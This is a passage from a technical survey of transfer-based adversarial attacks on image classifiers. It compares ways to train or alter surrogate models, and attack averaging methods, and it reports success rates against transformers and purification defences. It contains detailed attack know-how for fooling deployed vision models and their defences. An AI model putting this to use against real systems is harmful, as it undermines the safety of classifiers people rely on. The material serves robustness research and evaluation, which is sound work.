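| Light adversarial training | 62.45% | 49.74% | 8 (CIFAR-10), 4 (ImageNet) |
| SAM with a large $\rho$ | 85.50% | 48.75% | 2 |

SAM beat early stopping on both datasets even though it trained for the full number of epochs, so short training isn't necessary for good transfer. Strong regularisation isn't sufficient either, since heavier weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made ResNet-50 a worse surrogate. Flatness explains these results better than avoided overfitting does, but it can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the weights from the last part of training also finds flatter regions and helped much less. Gubri and colleagues point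 out that averaging stays in the same loss valley as ordinary training, whereas SAM reaches different ones.

On ImageNet, whether SAM or light adversarial training does better depends on the target model, which the averages don't show. SAM did better on ResNet-152 (70.3% against 62.5%) but much worse on Inception-v3 (20.5% against 40.8%) and the vision transformer (4.0% against 17.4%). SAM seems to remove quirks of the individual network more than those shared by its architecture family.

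It isn't obvious why flatness in the weights should affect perturbations of the image. Part of the reason is that some weight changes are equivalent to image changes. If a network's first layer computes $Wx$, then perturbing the image by $\delta$ has the same effect on that layer as changing the weights by

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

because $\Delta W\,x = W\delta$. A network that tolerates small changes to $W$ must therefore tolerate some changes to the image. The link is loose, though, because SAM tests one change of weights on a whole batch of images, while a perturbation is tailored to a single image.

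Zhang and colleagues found that SAM did make surrogates smoother in input space, but less so than direct penalties on the input gradient. Its main advantage was better alignment. They therefore combined SAM with a penalty on the length of either the loss gradient or the gradients of the logits. For a ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 as the target, they measured:

| Surrogate training | Gradient alignment | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Surrogate's accuracy |
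|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 94.40% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 92.76% |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% | 94.46% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 95.20% |
| SAM and loss-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.2% | 95.5% | 92.72% |
| SAM and logit-gradient penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% | 95.16% |

In the shared-and-private example, raising alignment from 0.141 to 0.219 means the private part of the surrogate's gradient shrinks from about 2.5 times the length of the shared part to about 1.4 times. An attacker would need to average about three ordinary surrogates to get the same improvement.

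Combining methods doesn't always help. At 4/255, adding the loss-gradient penalty to SAM lowered success on all four CIFAR-10 targets. On DenseNet-121, success fell from 88.5% to 65.4%, below the 70.7% from an ordinary surrogate. Alignment matters most when the perturbation budget is small, and the penalty removed much of the alignment gained with SAM. The same combination worked well on ImageNette, where at 8/255 it raised success on DenseNet-121 from 72.8% with SAM alone to 92.6%.

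Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM improves alignment because it produces one network that behaves like the average of many, though they call this speculative. They also compared public vision transformers as surrogates. Attacks crafted on a standard ViT-B/16 fooled six other networks 23.8% to 50.0% of the time, and attacks crafted on a version trained with SAM did so 40.5% to 75.2% of the time. The difference can't be attributed to SAM alone, because the standard version had also been through large-scale pre-training and strong data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety.

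Data augmentation can make a surrogate much less effective for attacks. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one image into another and splits the label between their classes in proportion to area. Even when Zhang and colleagues used it with a probability of only 0.1, attack success on VGG-16 at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to 37.6%.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Mixed images can improve a surrogate if their labels come from another network. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, trained surrogates to reproduce the probabilities $q_k(x)$ of an already trained network, called the teacher:

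$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k q_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

"Dark knowledge" is the information in the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a papillon, a small dog, a probability of 0.90 for papillon and 0.08 for chihuahua. To match these probabilities, the surrogate has to keep the two logits $\ln(0.90/0.08) \approx 2.4$ apart, so it must learn which features of the photograph also suggest a chihuahua. An ordinary label would push the logits apart without limit. Label smoothing would treat a chihuahua and a goldfish as equally likely mistakes, which may be why it makes surrogates worse even though it also softens the labels.

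A teacher's predictions are nearly certain for most of the images it trained on, so they add little to the ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues therefore mixed or masked the images and used the teacher to label the results. With CutMix, this produced clearly less certain labels for about 40% of CIFAR-10 images. CutMix improved their surrogates when they used the teacher's labels, but made them worse with its standard labels, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

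Yang and colleagues combined their surrogates with a strong untargeted attack and tested them on nine targets. When the teacher had the same architecture as the surrogate, attack success rose by up to 21.6 points for ResNet-18, 23.6 for DenseNet-121 and 11.0 for MobileNetV2. With other teachers, the largest gains were 25.7, 36.8 and 26.3 points. These are maximums over the nine targets, so typical gains were smaller. The same-architecture gains are still informative, because those surrogates had no other architecture to learn from.

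An earlier method trained one surrogate to imitate an ensemble of teachers, using their average output mixed with the true label as the target. Model alignment applies a similar idea to a surrogate that is already trained. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma et al., 2023) fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its predictions closer to those of a second, independently trained "witness" model. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) extends this to the models' internal features, matching them across the whole image and within local regions, on both clean images and adversarial examples.

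Alignment helps only if the surrogate learns what the two models share. In the shared-and-private example, two ordinary models have an alignment of 0.10. If the surrogate copied the witness perfectly, it would replace its own quirks with the witness's, and its alignment with a third model would still be 0.10. If its gradient became the average of the two, alignment would rise to 0.13, but the attacker could get the same result by attacking both models at once, so that attack is the baseline alignment has to outperform. To do better, the surrogate has to learn the witness's general features without its quirks. This is plausible when the architectures differ, because each model's quirks may be hard for the other to reproduce.

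### What each method costs

The figures below show how much accuracy each method loses, but they can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different datasets. High accuracy is much easier to keep with ten classes than with ImageNet's 1,000.

| Method | What training penalises | Training needed | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light adversarial training | High loss at nearby images | Full training at 4 to 8 times the usual cost | 96.74% to 95.99% (ImageNette) |
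| Lipschitz regularisation | Steep gradients and curvature in either direction | 10 epochs of fine-tuning | Not reported |
| Early stopping | Nothing extra | Less than usual | Slightly below its peak |
| SAM with a large $\rho$ | High loss at nearby weights | Full training at twice the usual cost | 75.7% to 74.5% (ImageNet) |
| SAM and logit-gradient penalty | High loss at nearby weights and steep logits | Full training on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on ImageNette | 94.40% to 95.16% (CIFAR-10) |
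| Teacher's labels | Disagreement with the teacher | New training, plus a trained teacher | Probably a small change, since the teacher is usually right |
| Model alignment | Disagreement with a witness model | Fine-tuning, plus a trained witness | Depends on the witness and the strength of the penalty |
| Score matching (DRA) | Steep gradients and downward curvature | 20 epochs of fine-tuning, 160 hours for ResNet-50 | 76.13% to 61.06% (ImageNet) |

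Like light adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation, score matching reshapes the surrogate's loss around each training image, but only score matching rewards upward curvature. It lowers accuracy by 15 points, by far the largest drop in the table, although Lipschitz regularisation might come close, since no one has measured its effect on accuracy.

Separate experiments allow a rough comparison of DRA and light adversarial training. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ViT-B/16 as the target, DRA raised untargeted success from 3.82% to 58.46% at a budget of 16/255. In Gubri and colleagues' tests on the same pair of architectures, light adversarial training raised it from 3.7% to 38.5% with half that budget. The attacks used different images and numbers of steps, so these results don't establish which surrogate is better. Still, they make light adversarial training the obvious alternative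 to DRA for an attacker who expects a target unlike the surrogate. When the two are similar, SAM works at least as well as light adversarial training and takes less compute.

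## How can the attack be regularised when the surrogate is fixed?

An attacker who downloads a surrogate and doesn't want to retrain it can still change how the attack uses it. Most such methods replace the gradient at one point on one network with an average over successive steps, altered copies of the image, nearby points, nearby weight settings or several networks.

Averaging removes only the part of the gradient that varies between samples. Any private part that stays the same across samples limits how far averaging can raise alignment, just as quirks common to all ResNets limit an ensemble of ResNets. A good averaging method therefore has to vary as much of the private part as possible while leaving the shared part unchanged.

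### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' momentum attack averages over the steps already taken. It keeps a running sum $g$ of past gradients and follows the sign of the sum:

$$g^{(i+1)} = \mu\, g^{(i)} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{(i)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{(i)}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g^{(i+1)}\big)\Big)$$

Attackers usually set $\mu = 1$, so old gradients keep their full weight. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values prevents one large gradient from dominating. If a quirk of the surrogate affects only a small region, its contributions change as the image moves and partly cancel, while those of a feature that matters along the whole path add up.

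Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, tested many of these attacks with the same ResNet-50 surrogate and ten targets, including three transformers. Momentum raised the average untargeted success rate from 13.4% to 20.9%. As before, some of the gain may come from larger perturbations. Cancellation is also limited, because the gradients all come from one network at nearby points.

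A variant of momentum based on Nesterov's method computes each gradient at a point slightly further along the current direction. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared this variant with ordinary momentum, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Ordinary momentum fooled eight other networks 28.6% of the time on average, and the Nesterov variant fooled them 31.1% of the time.

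### Random input transformations

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced random resizing and padding. At each step, the attack draws a transformation $T_i$ and computes the gradient through it:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(T_i(x^{(i)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The surrogate computes $f(x)$, but this step attacks $f(T_i(x))$, a different function of the original image, so the attacker gets a new model without training one. Shrinking the image by a few pixels will break a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters, but should not break one that resembles part of an object. In Liu and colleagues' tests, random resizing raised the average success rate from 13.4% to 27.7%, more than momentum did.

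Guo and colleagues take this idea much further. Their attack, OPS, averages gradients over many transformations and random shifts $u$ of the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{u,\,T}\Big[L\big(T(x + \delta + u),\, y\big)\Big]$$

It chains up to four basic operations, such as scaling and resizing, and draws shifts of up to three times the perturbation budget. It then follows the averaged gradient with momentum. Each of its ten steps can use hundreds of gradients. These are the success rates with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255:

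| Gradient computations per image | Vision transformer (ViT) | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 58.7% | 82.1% |
| 1,010 | 71.2% | 89.9% |
| 9,010 | 76.3% | 93.6% |

The first fourfold increase in computation gained 12.5 points on ViT, but a further ninefold increase gained only 5.1. We would expect this if the transformations leave some of what is specific to the surrogate unchanged.

The variety of the samples matters as well as their number. On images, it made little difference whether Guo and colleagues added more transformations or more shifts. On 3D point clouds, where most of their transformations were rigid movements of the whole object, extra shifts helped more than extra transformations. When very little computation was available, random resizing did better than OPS, because OPS often drew less useful operations.

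### Favouring skip connections

Another way to change the gradient is to alter backpropagation. Like IAA, *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) reduces the influence of a ResNet's residual modules $F_l$, but only in the backward calculation. With $h_l$ for the input to block $l$, it shrinks the gradient that passes back through each module by a factor $\gamma < 1$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_l} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l+1}}\left(I + \gamma\,\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial h_l}\right)$$

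The surrogate's predictions therefore don't change. The method most weakens routes that pass through many modules. The hope is that these routes carry more of what is specific to the surrogate, while the direct route along the skip connections carries more of the simple features that networks share.

This method penalises part of the gradient instead of averaging it, so it should combine well with the methods above. Liu and colleagues' results bear this out. These are averages over their ten targets:

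| Attack | Ordinary backpropagation | Favouring skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.4% | 21.5% |
| Momentum | 20.9% | 28.5% |
| Image scaling | 17.3% | 27.5% |
| Random resizing | 27.7% | 38.4% |

The gain is between 7 and 11 points in every row. The obvious limitation is that the surrogate must have skip connections.

### Flat regions around the adversarial example

Several attacks look for a region of input space where the surrogate's loss is both high and flat, which protects against small differences between models but doesn't guarantee transfer.

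Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, measures flatness by the largest fall in the loss near the adversarial example $x'$. Before each update, it takes several small steps to find the nearby point where the attack works worst, and then computes the gradient there:

$$\max_{x'}\; \min_{\|u\|_\infty \le \rho} L(x' + u, y)$$

RAP's inner search takes a lot of computation. When Liu and colleagues allowed 40 gradient computations per attack, RAP succeeded 5.4% of the time and plain PGD 8.0%. With 400, RAP succeeded 9.7% of the time.

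PGN, short for penalising gradient norm, penalises the steepness of the loss instead. It maximises $L - \lambda\|\nabla L\|$, whose gradient involves the Hessian $H$. Write $g(x)$ for the loss gradient and $v = g(x)/\|g(x)\|$ for its direction. Comparing two gradients a short distance $h$ apart avoids computing the Hessian:

$$g(x) - \lambda H v \;\approx\; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{h}\big(g(x) - g(x - hv)\big) = (1-c)\,g(x) + c\,g(x - hv), \qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{h}$$

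The penalty becomes a weighted average of the gradient at the current point and the gradient at a point slightly downhill. PGN computes this average at many random points around the image.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that such an attack can settle on a small flat patch surrounded by steep drops, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack, AFA, penalises both the largest fall in the loss and the steepest nearby gradient. For each random sample, it computes a gradient $g_0$ there and three more, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, at points a short step away. It then follows

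$$g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + \lambda\Big(\tfrac12(g_1 - g_0) + \tfrac12(g_3 - g_2)\Big)$$

The bracket contains the two penalties. The researchers added $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ outside it because without them the attack began to move in the wrong direction after about seven steps.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, AFA fooled Inception-v4 95.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% for PGN and 80.6% for RAP. On a vision transformer, the rates were 56.7%, 50.7% and 23.7%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AFA's advantage over PGN on the same transformer was only one percentage point, at 48.7% against 47.7%.

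These gains are weak evidence for the new penalty. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to half the step size, or about 0.003, so the bracket changes each gradient's weight by less than 0.2%, leaving almost exactly an equal average of four gradients. The points for $g_1$ and $g_3$ lie downhill from those for $g_0$ and $g_2$, so each pair acts like PGN's penalty with $c = \tfrac12$. AFA is therefore close to PGN with twice as many gradients per sample, and some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

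Niu and colleagues' gradient-guided sampling, or GGS, raises a further doubt about the role of flatness. It also averages gradients at 20 points around the image before each step, but each point lies in the direction of the previous sample's gradient:

$$\hat x_i = x' + |r_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is random noise of up to twice the perturbation budget, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. GGS thus samples uphill, while PGN and AFA sample downhill. By the calculation above, averaging with an uphill gradient should favour steepness over short distances. Yet GGS transferred better than PGN, with an average success rate of 79.9% against PGN's 73.8% on the eight networks other than the ResNet-50 surrogate. Its examples also lay in flatter regions of the surrogate's loss.

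The distances in GGS are too large for the calculation to be reliable, so this is not a contradiction. But it suggests that the choice of sample points matters in ways a simple steepness penalty doesn't capture. Niu and colleagues tested this choice directly by keeping the number of samples fixed:

| Where the attack samples gradients | Average success on eight other networks |
|---|---|
| At random around the image | 63.7% |
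| Along the running sum of sampled gradients | 58.8% |
| Along the previous sampled gradient (GGS) | 79.9% |

Following the running sum made the later gradients very similar to one another, so averaging them cancelled little. Random points gave varied gradients, but their average pointed less reliably towards a high loss. GGS kept the gradients varied while still sampling where the loss was likely to be high. It also fooled the surrogate more often than random sampling did, so better optimisation accounts for part of its gain. All three versions used 200 gradient computations per image, 20 times as many as ordinary momentum, so comparing them with one another is much fairer than comparing any of them with momentum.

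### Temporary changes to the weights

If a perturbation depends on the exact values of the surrogate's weights, changing the weights slightly should weaken the perturbation. The attacker can make such changes during the attack and restore the original weights afterwards. Random changes are the easiest to make. Ghost networks, for instance, randomly alter parts of the surrogate's internal structure at each step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this raised PGD's average success rate only from 13.4% to 14.8%.

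Other attacks choose the changes to the surrogate deliberately. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the adversarial examples to adjust the surrogate, aiming for a smoother model and a flatter loss around each example. The method needs no training data.

Liu and colleagues' own attack, BMAT, updates the weights $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$ together:

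$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\Big[L_\theta(x+\delta, y) + \tau L_\theta(x, y)\Big], \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta + \beta\,\nabla_\delta L_\theta(x+\delta, y)$$

The weight update trains the surrogate to classify both the clean and the perturbed image correctly. The perturbation then has to raise the loss again. This amounts to a few steps of adversarial training on the images under attack. Quirks of the surrogate that a small weight change can remove stop being useful, so the perturbation should come to rely on features that are harder to remove by training.

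BMAT uses these updates to learn a starting perturbation, which it evaluates on a second model. It then usually restores the surrogate and runs an ordinary attack from that perturbation. This raised the average success rate of PGD from 13.4% to 18.4% and of the momentum attack from 20.9% to 29.2%.

The second model in these tests was Inception-v3, so BMAT used information unavailable to a single-surrogate attack. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with randomly varied versions of ResNet-50 in its place. The average was still 18.9%, but the gain was very uneven. Success rose from 36.6% to 63.2% on MobileNet, but only from 4.2% to 4.3% on ViT. Varying one network evidently does little to address the differences between its whole family and transformers.

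The mathematical case for the learned start is also incomplete. The formula for improving the starting perturbation uses the derivative of the inner objective with respect to that perturbation. But the paper's definition of the inner objective doesn't include the starting perturbation, so the derivative would be zero. The evidence for BMAT is therefore experimental.

Some of that evidence isolates the effect of the weight updates. When Liu and colleagues kept updating the weights throughout the final attack, average success rose from 46.5% to 49.3% for a version that also used momentum and random resizing. On networks that label every pixel, adding weight updates to the learned start strengthened the attack against transformers but slightly weakened it against convolutional networks. We would expect this trade-off if the updates remove features that only similar networks share.

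### Several surrogates at once

Attacking an ensemble averages over real differences between networks, so it can remove quirks that would survive any alteration of a single surrogate. The simplest quantity to average is the loss, but this gives the most weight to models that the attack has already fooled. With two classes, the gradient of model $k$'s loss has length $(1-p_k)\|d_k\|$, where $p_k$ is its probability for the true class and $d_k$ is the difference between its logit gradients. The factor $1-p_k$ is 0.01 for a model that still gives the true class a probability of 99%, and 0.9 for one whose probability has fallen to 10%.

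Dong and colleagues instead average the logits before computing the loss:

$$\bar z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z^{(k)}(x)$$

All the $d_k$ then share the same factor, so models that the attack has not yet fooled still influence its direction. Later methods reweight the models or reduce the disagreement between their gradients.

Zheng and colleagues combine an ensemble with a search for flat regions. Their attack, DRAP, changes RAP by finding a separate worst nearby point for each model:

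$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\; \min_{\|u_k\|_\infty \le \rho} L_k(x' + u_k, y)$$

A single shared $u$ has to lower the loss on every model at once, so it tests flatness less strongly than a separate $u$ fitted to each model. To save computation, DRAP processes the models one at a time and uses momentum to carry information from one to the next. It starts with ordinary steps and searches for flatness only later, because searching from the start slows the attack.

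The ensemble is also unusually large, with 200 surrogates. Zheng and colleagues trained five architectures, including a vision transformer and two adversarially trained networks, for 40 more epochs each at a high, constant learning rate. They saved each model after every epoch. They used different architectures to reduce the gap between the surrogates and the target. The extra training changes the surrogates, so DRAP doesn't strictly leave them fixed, but its purpose is to collect varied models rather than to improve any one of them.

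At a budget of 4/255, DRAP fooled ordinarily trained convolutional networks 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for RAP. However, DRAP used 195 models in addition to the five original networks, while RAP and the other methods used only those five. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the additional models from that of the separate flatness searches, though Zheng and colleagues report that both help.

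The results for the rivals are easier to interpret, since they attacked the same five networks:

| Attack on the five networks | Average success on convolutional networks |
|---|---|
| Iterative attack with averaged logits | 40.4% |
| The same attack with momentum | 55.1% |
| SVRE, which reduces disagreement between gradients | 48.2% |
| SMER, which reweights the models | 58.5% |
| SIA, which transforms parts of the image | 82.9% |

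More elaborate ways of combining the gradients did little better than momentum, and SVRE did worse. Transforming the image helped far more, even though the attacker already had five quite different architectures. SIA also slightly outperformed DRAP on these targets, without using the 200 models. Input transformations and ensembles seem to remove different quirks of the surrogates, so an attacker has good reason to use both.

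### Adding these methods to a score-matched surrogate

Score matching is meant to shrink the private part before the attack begins, which would leave less for averaging to remove. In the shared-and-private example, averaging nine surrogates more than doubled the alignment. If fine-tuning had already cut the private part's length from 3 to 0.5, the same averaging would raise the alignment only from 0.28 to 0.31.

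Zhu and colleagues' tests of DRA fit this pattern. Input transformations raised its success rate slightly, while momentum and changes that favour skip connections mostly lowered it. Momentum may lower it by mixing the fine-tuned gradient with gradients from earlier points. Input transformations may avoid this problem because each transformed image still gets its own complete gradient, and DRA already fine-tunes on random crops.

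Liu and colleagues' test left more room for improvement. DRA averaged 20.5% on their ten targets, and adding BMAT raised this to 21.5%, with gains of 0.2 to 1.7 points on individual networks. BMAT had added 5.1 points to PGD on the original surrogate. Its smaller gain with DRA supports the idea that the two methods remove some of the same quirks, although BMAT's weight updates might also disturb the fine-tuned gradients.

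In this comparison, DRA did no better than momentum on the unmodified ResNet-50 and did worse than random resizing. Success rates were low for every attack, which suggests a small perturbation budget, where DRA is weakest. An attacker with a score-matched surrogate should therefore try input transformations first, and test momentum and skip-connection changes on other models before relying on either.

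## When do transfer attacks on image classifiers succeed?

The same attack's success rate can differ widely between papers. DRA fooled most convolutional networks more than 90% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but its success rate averaged 20.5% in BMAT's tests. Part of that gap comes from real differences in conditions, such as the perturbation budget and the target, and part comes from how researchers set up their comparisons.

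### How reliable are published success rates?

Wang and colleagues ran about a hundred attacks under a common protocol. Most untargeted attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet images, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each attack's average covers ResNet-50, seven other standard networks and five defences.

Several newer attacks did worse than older ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, while the earlier VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out strong competing attacks. Some papers, for example, compared a new image transformation with attacks that don't transform the image, which are usually weaker.

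Even this ranking isn't quite fair, because VMI-FGSM computes many gradients per step and AI-FGTM only one. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, which introduced the TA-Bench benchmark, controlled for this difference. It took three methods that average gradients over randomly altered inputs, including the one behind VMI-FGSM, and compared each with a simple baseline that made the same kind of alteration and computed the same number of gradients. The baselines transferred better in all three cases, so the gains probably came from the averaging and not from the idea each paper proposed.

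Another problem is that researchers often test a new method on top of a weak attack. TA-Bench therefore ran each method twice, first with I-FGSM and then with a stronger attack that combines momentum, random resizing, shifts, noise and randomly dropped patches of the perturbation. The budget was 8/255, and every target classified the clean images correctly. These are average success rates on nine other networks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

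| Method | With I-FGSM | With the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 12.21% | 64.30% |
| NAA, which disrupts important features | 29.66% | 61.96% |
| Favouring skip connections | 27.44% | 68.03% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 52.51% | 57.00% |
| DRA | 51.45% | 48.90% |
| LGV, which collects many versions of the surrogate | 25.16% | 68.18% |
| Bayesian attack | 36.60% | 72.91% |

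The two methods that did best with I-FGSM did worst with the combined attack. The researchers had chosen the combination because it worked well on ordinary surrogates, so it may not suit the others, and its momentum could disturb DRA's gradients. But even with I-FGSM, DRA did no better than adversarial training, a comparison that Zhu and colleagues' paper doesn't include. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DRA averaged 86.4% at 16/255, more than any other attack that modifies the surrogate.

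Smaller details of a test also affect the result. Many studies skip the resizing and cropping that deployed classifiers usually apply to an image. When TA-Bench restored those steps, the targets' average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each adversarial example as an ordinary image file before testing it, because this rounds pixel values to whole numbers and removes finer changes. They also recommend using the newest public ResNet weights, which are more robust than the old ones. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), which evaluated 23 attacks against 11 defences, also found problems with earlier tests.

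### Architecture

Attacking several surrogates at once helps most against networks that resemble them. Wang and colleagues ran a momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone and on four convolutional networks together: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The four-surrogate attack fooled each of its own surrogates more than 99% of the time. On other models, the untargeted success rates were:

| Target | ResNet-50 alone | Four surrogates |
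|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 40.6% | 43.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 31.4% |
| HGD, a trained denoiser | 17.9% | 63.0% |
| NRP, a trained purifier | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| DiffPure, a diffusion purifier | 13.3% | 20.6% |

The first four targets are all vision transformers, but some resemble the surrogates more than others. Visformer combines convolutions with a transformer's attention layers, and the attack fooled it about twice as often as it fooled the plain ViT. The four convolutional surrogates evidently share quirks that averaging can't remove, as we would expect from the shared-and-private example.

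Attackers can also use a vision transformer as the surrogate. In TA-Bench, the combined attack with weakened residual gradients fooled convolutional networks 63% to 72% of the time with ViT-B as the surrogate, and transformers 52% to 63% of the time with ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was still a much better surrogate than ViT-B against VGG-19 and Inception-v3, fooling them 97% and 92% of the time. A study that tested only those two older targets would therefore have ranked ResNet-50 above ViT-B.

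Transfer success depends on how the surrogate was trained as well as on its architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently. When they were used as surrogates for an attack designed for transformers, the average success rates were 64%, 81% and 75%, respectively.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect with OPS, which averages over many transformations. Replacing a ResNet-50 surrogate with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, raised the attack's success rate from 65.0% to 92.8% on ViT-B and from 67.2% to 96.6% on Swin-B. Benchmarks that use ResNet-50 as the only surrogate therefore understate what an attacker can do with a more modern public model.

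### Defences

The lower rows of the table are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues count every wrong prediction as a success, including any the target would have made without an attack. Against the adversarially trained classifier, plain I-FGSM had a success rate of 39.7% and the four-surrogate attack 43.4%, although the second is far stronger elsewhere. Most of those errors are probably mistakes the classifier also makes on clean images. The same is probably true of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Its error rate was 26.2% under I-FGSM and 31.4% under the stronger attack.

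Purifiers are meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. NRP does this with a trained network, but the four-surrogate attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time. DiffPure adds noise and then reconstructs the image with a diffusion model, which destroys many fragile perturbations. The same attack succeeded only 20.6% of the time against DiffPure, but OPS succeeded 88.9% of the time with a single ResNet-50 as its surrogate. A perturbation that survives hundreds of transformations seems to survive DiffPure too.

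Attackers can also put a purifier in front of the surrogate and compute gradients through both. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this with a small diffusion purifier called DDIM and a perturbation budget of only 4/255. Ordinary PGD on the bare classifier fooled the version protected by DiffPure 6.0% of the time. Adding DDIM raised the rate to 63.6%. Across eight purifiers, the rate ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%, even though some of them only blur or compress the image.

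This result is weaker than it looks because the surrogate and every target used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier. The researchers did this to isolate the effect of the purifiers, but a real attacker would also have to guess the classifier. The experiment does show that keeping the choice of purifier secret offers little protection if the attacker has a strong purifier to develop the attack against. When the surrogate used a simple blurring filter instead of DDIM, success against DiffPure was only 7.4%.

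### Budget and aim

An attacker who needs a small perturbation, or a particular wrong answer, has a much harder task. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked 500 images that all their models classified correctly. These are average success rates on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Aim and budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
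| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS succeeded on ResNet-50 itself at least 95% of the time in every row, so the falling rates reflect a failure to transfer. The researchers suspect that untargeted attacks at 16/255 often work by spoiling the image rather than by finding a weakness the models share. An attack that damages recognisable parts of the object could fool many networks for reasons that have little to do with shared gradients, and a smaller budget makes that less likely. Perturbation size alone can't explain the transfer, though, since PGD had the same cap and hardly transferred.

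The targeted rates probably understate how well targeted attacks transfer, because the listed settings give the attacks only ten steps and targeted attacks usually need many more. Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps at 16/255. They tested L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, L2T reached the target class 41.5% of the time on ViT and 93.6% on Visformer.

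Using more surrogates does not make up for an unsuitable attack. The four-surrogate attack fooled the transformers 32.2% to 67.5% of the time when any error counted, but produced the target class at most 0.9% of the time. Defences also stop most targeted attacks. L2T succeeded 0.2% of the time against the adversarially trained classifier and 2.9% against DiffPure, although its success rate against the HGD denoiser was 86.8%. OPS was an exception, with success rates of 45.2% against the adversarially trained classifier and 39.1% against DiffPure.

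### Robust surrogates

Models with light adversarial training make better surrogates for attacks on ordinary networks. Studies seem to conflict on whether models trained more heavily to withstand attacks are also good surrogates.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures. They computed adversarial examples on four small networks, in ordinary and adversarially trained versions, and tested them on eight larger networks of each kind. With a budget of 16/255, the targets' average accuracy was:

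| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching to a robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by about 6 points and that of robust targets by 35. Each of these figures compares surrogates on the same targets. Comparing accuracy between ordinary and robust targets is risky, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images and the test included images that the targets may have misclassified even without an attack.

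Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that robust surrogates were much worse against ordinary targets. They ran nine attacks on a collection of 181 models, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. This table gives the average rise in the targets' error rate, in percentage points. The defended surrogate is the one of median robustness:

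| Surrogate and target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
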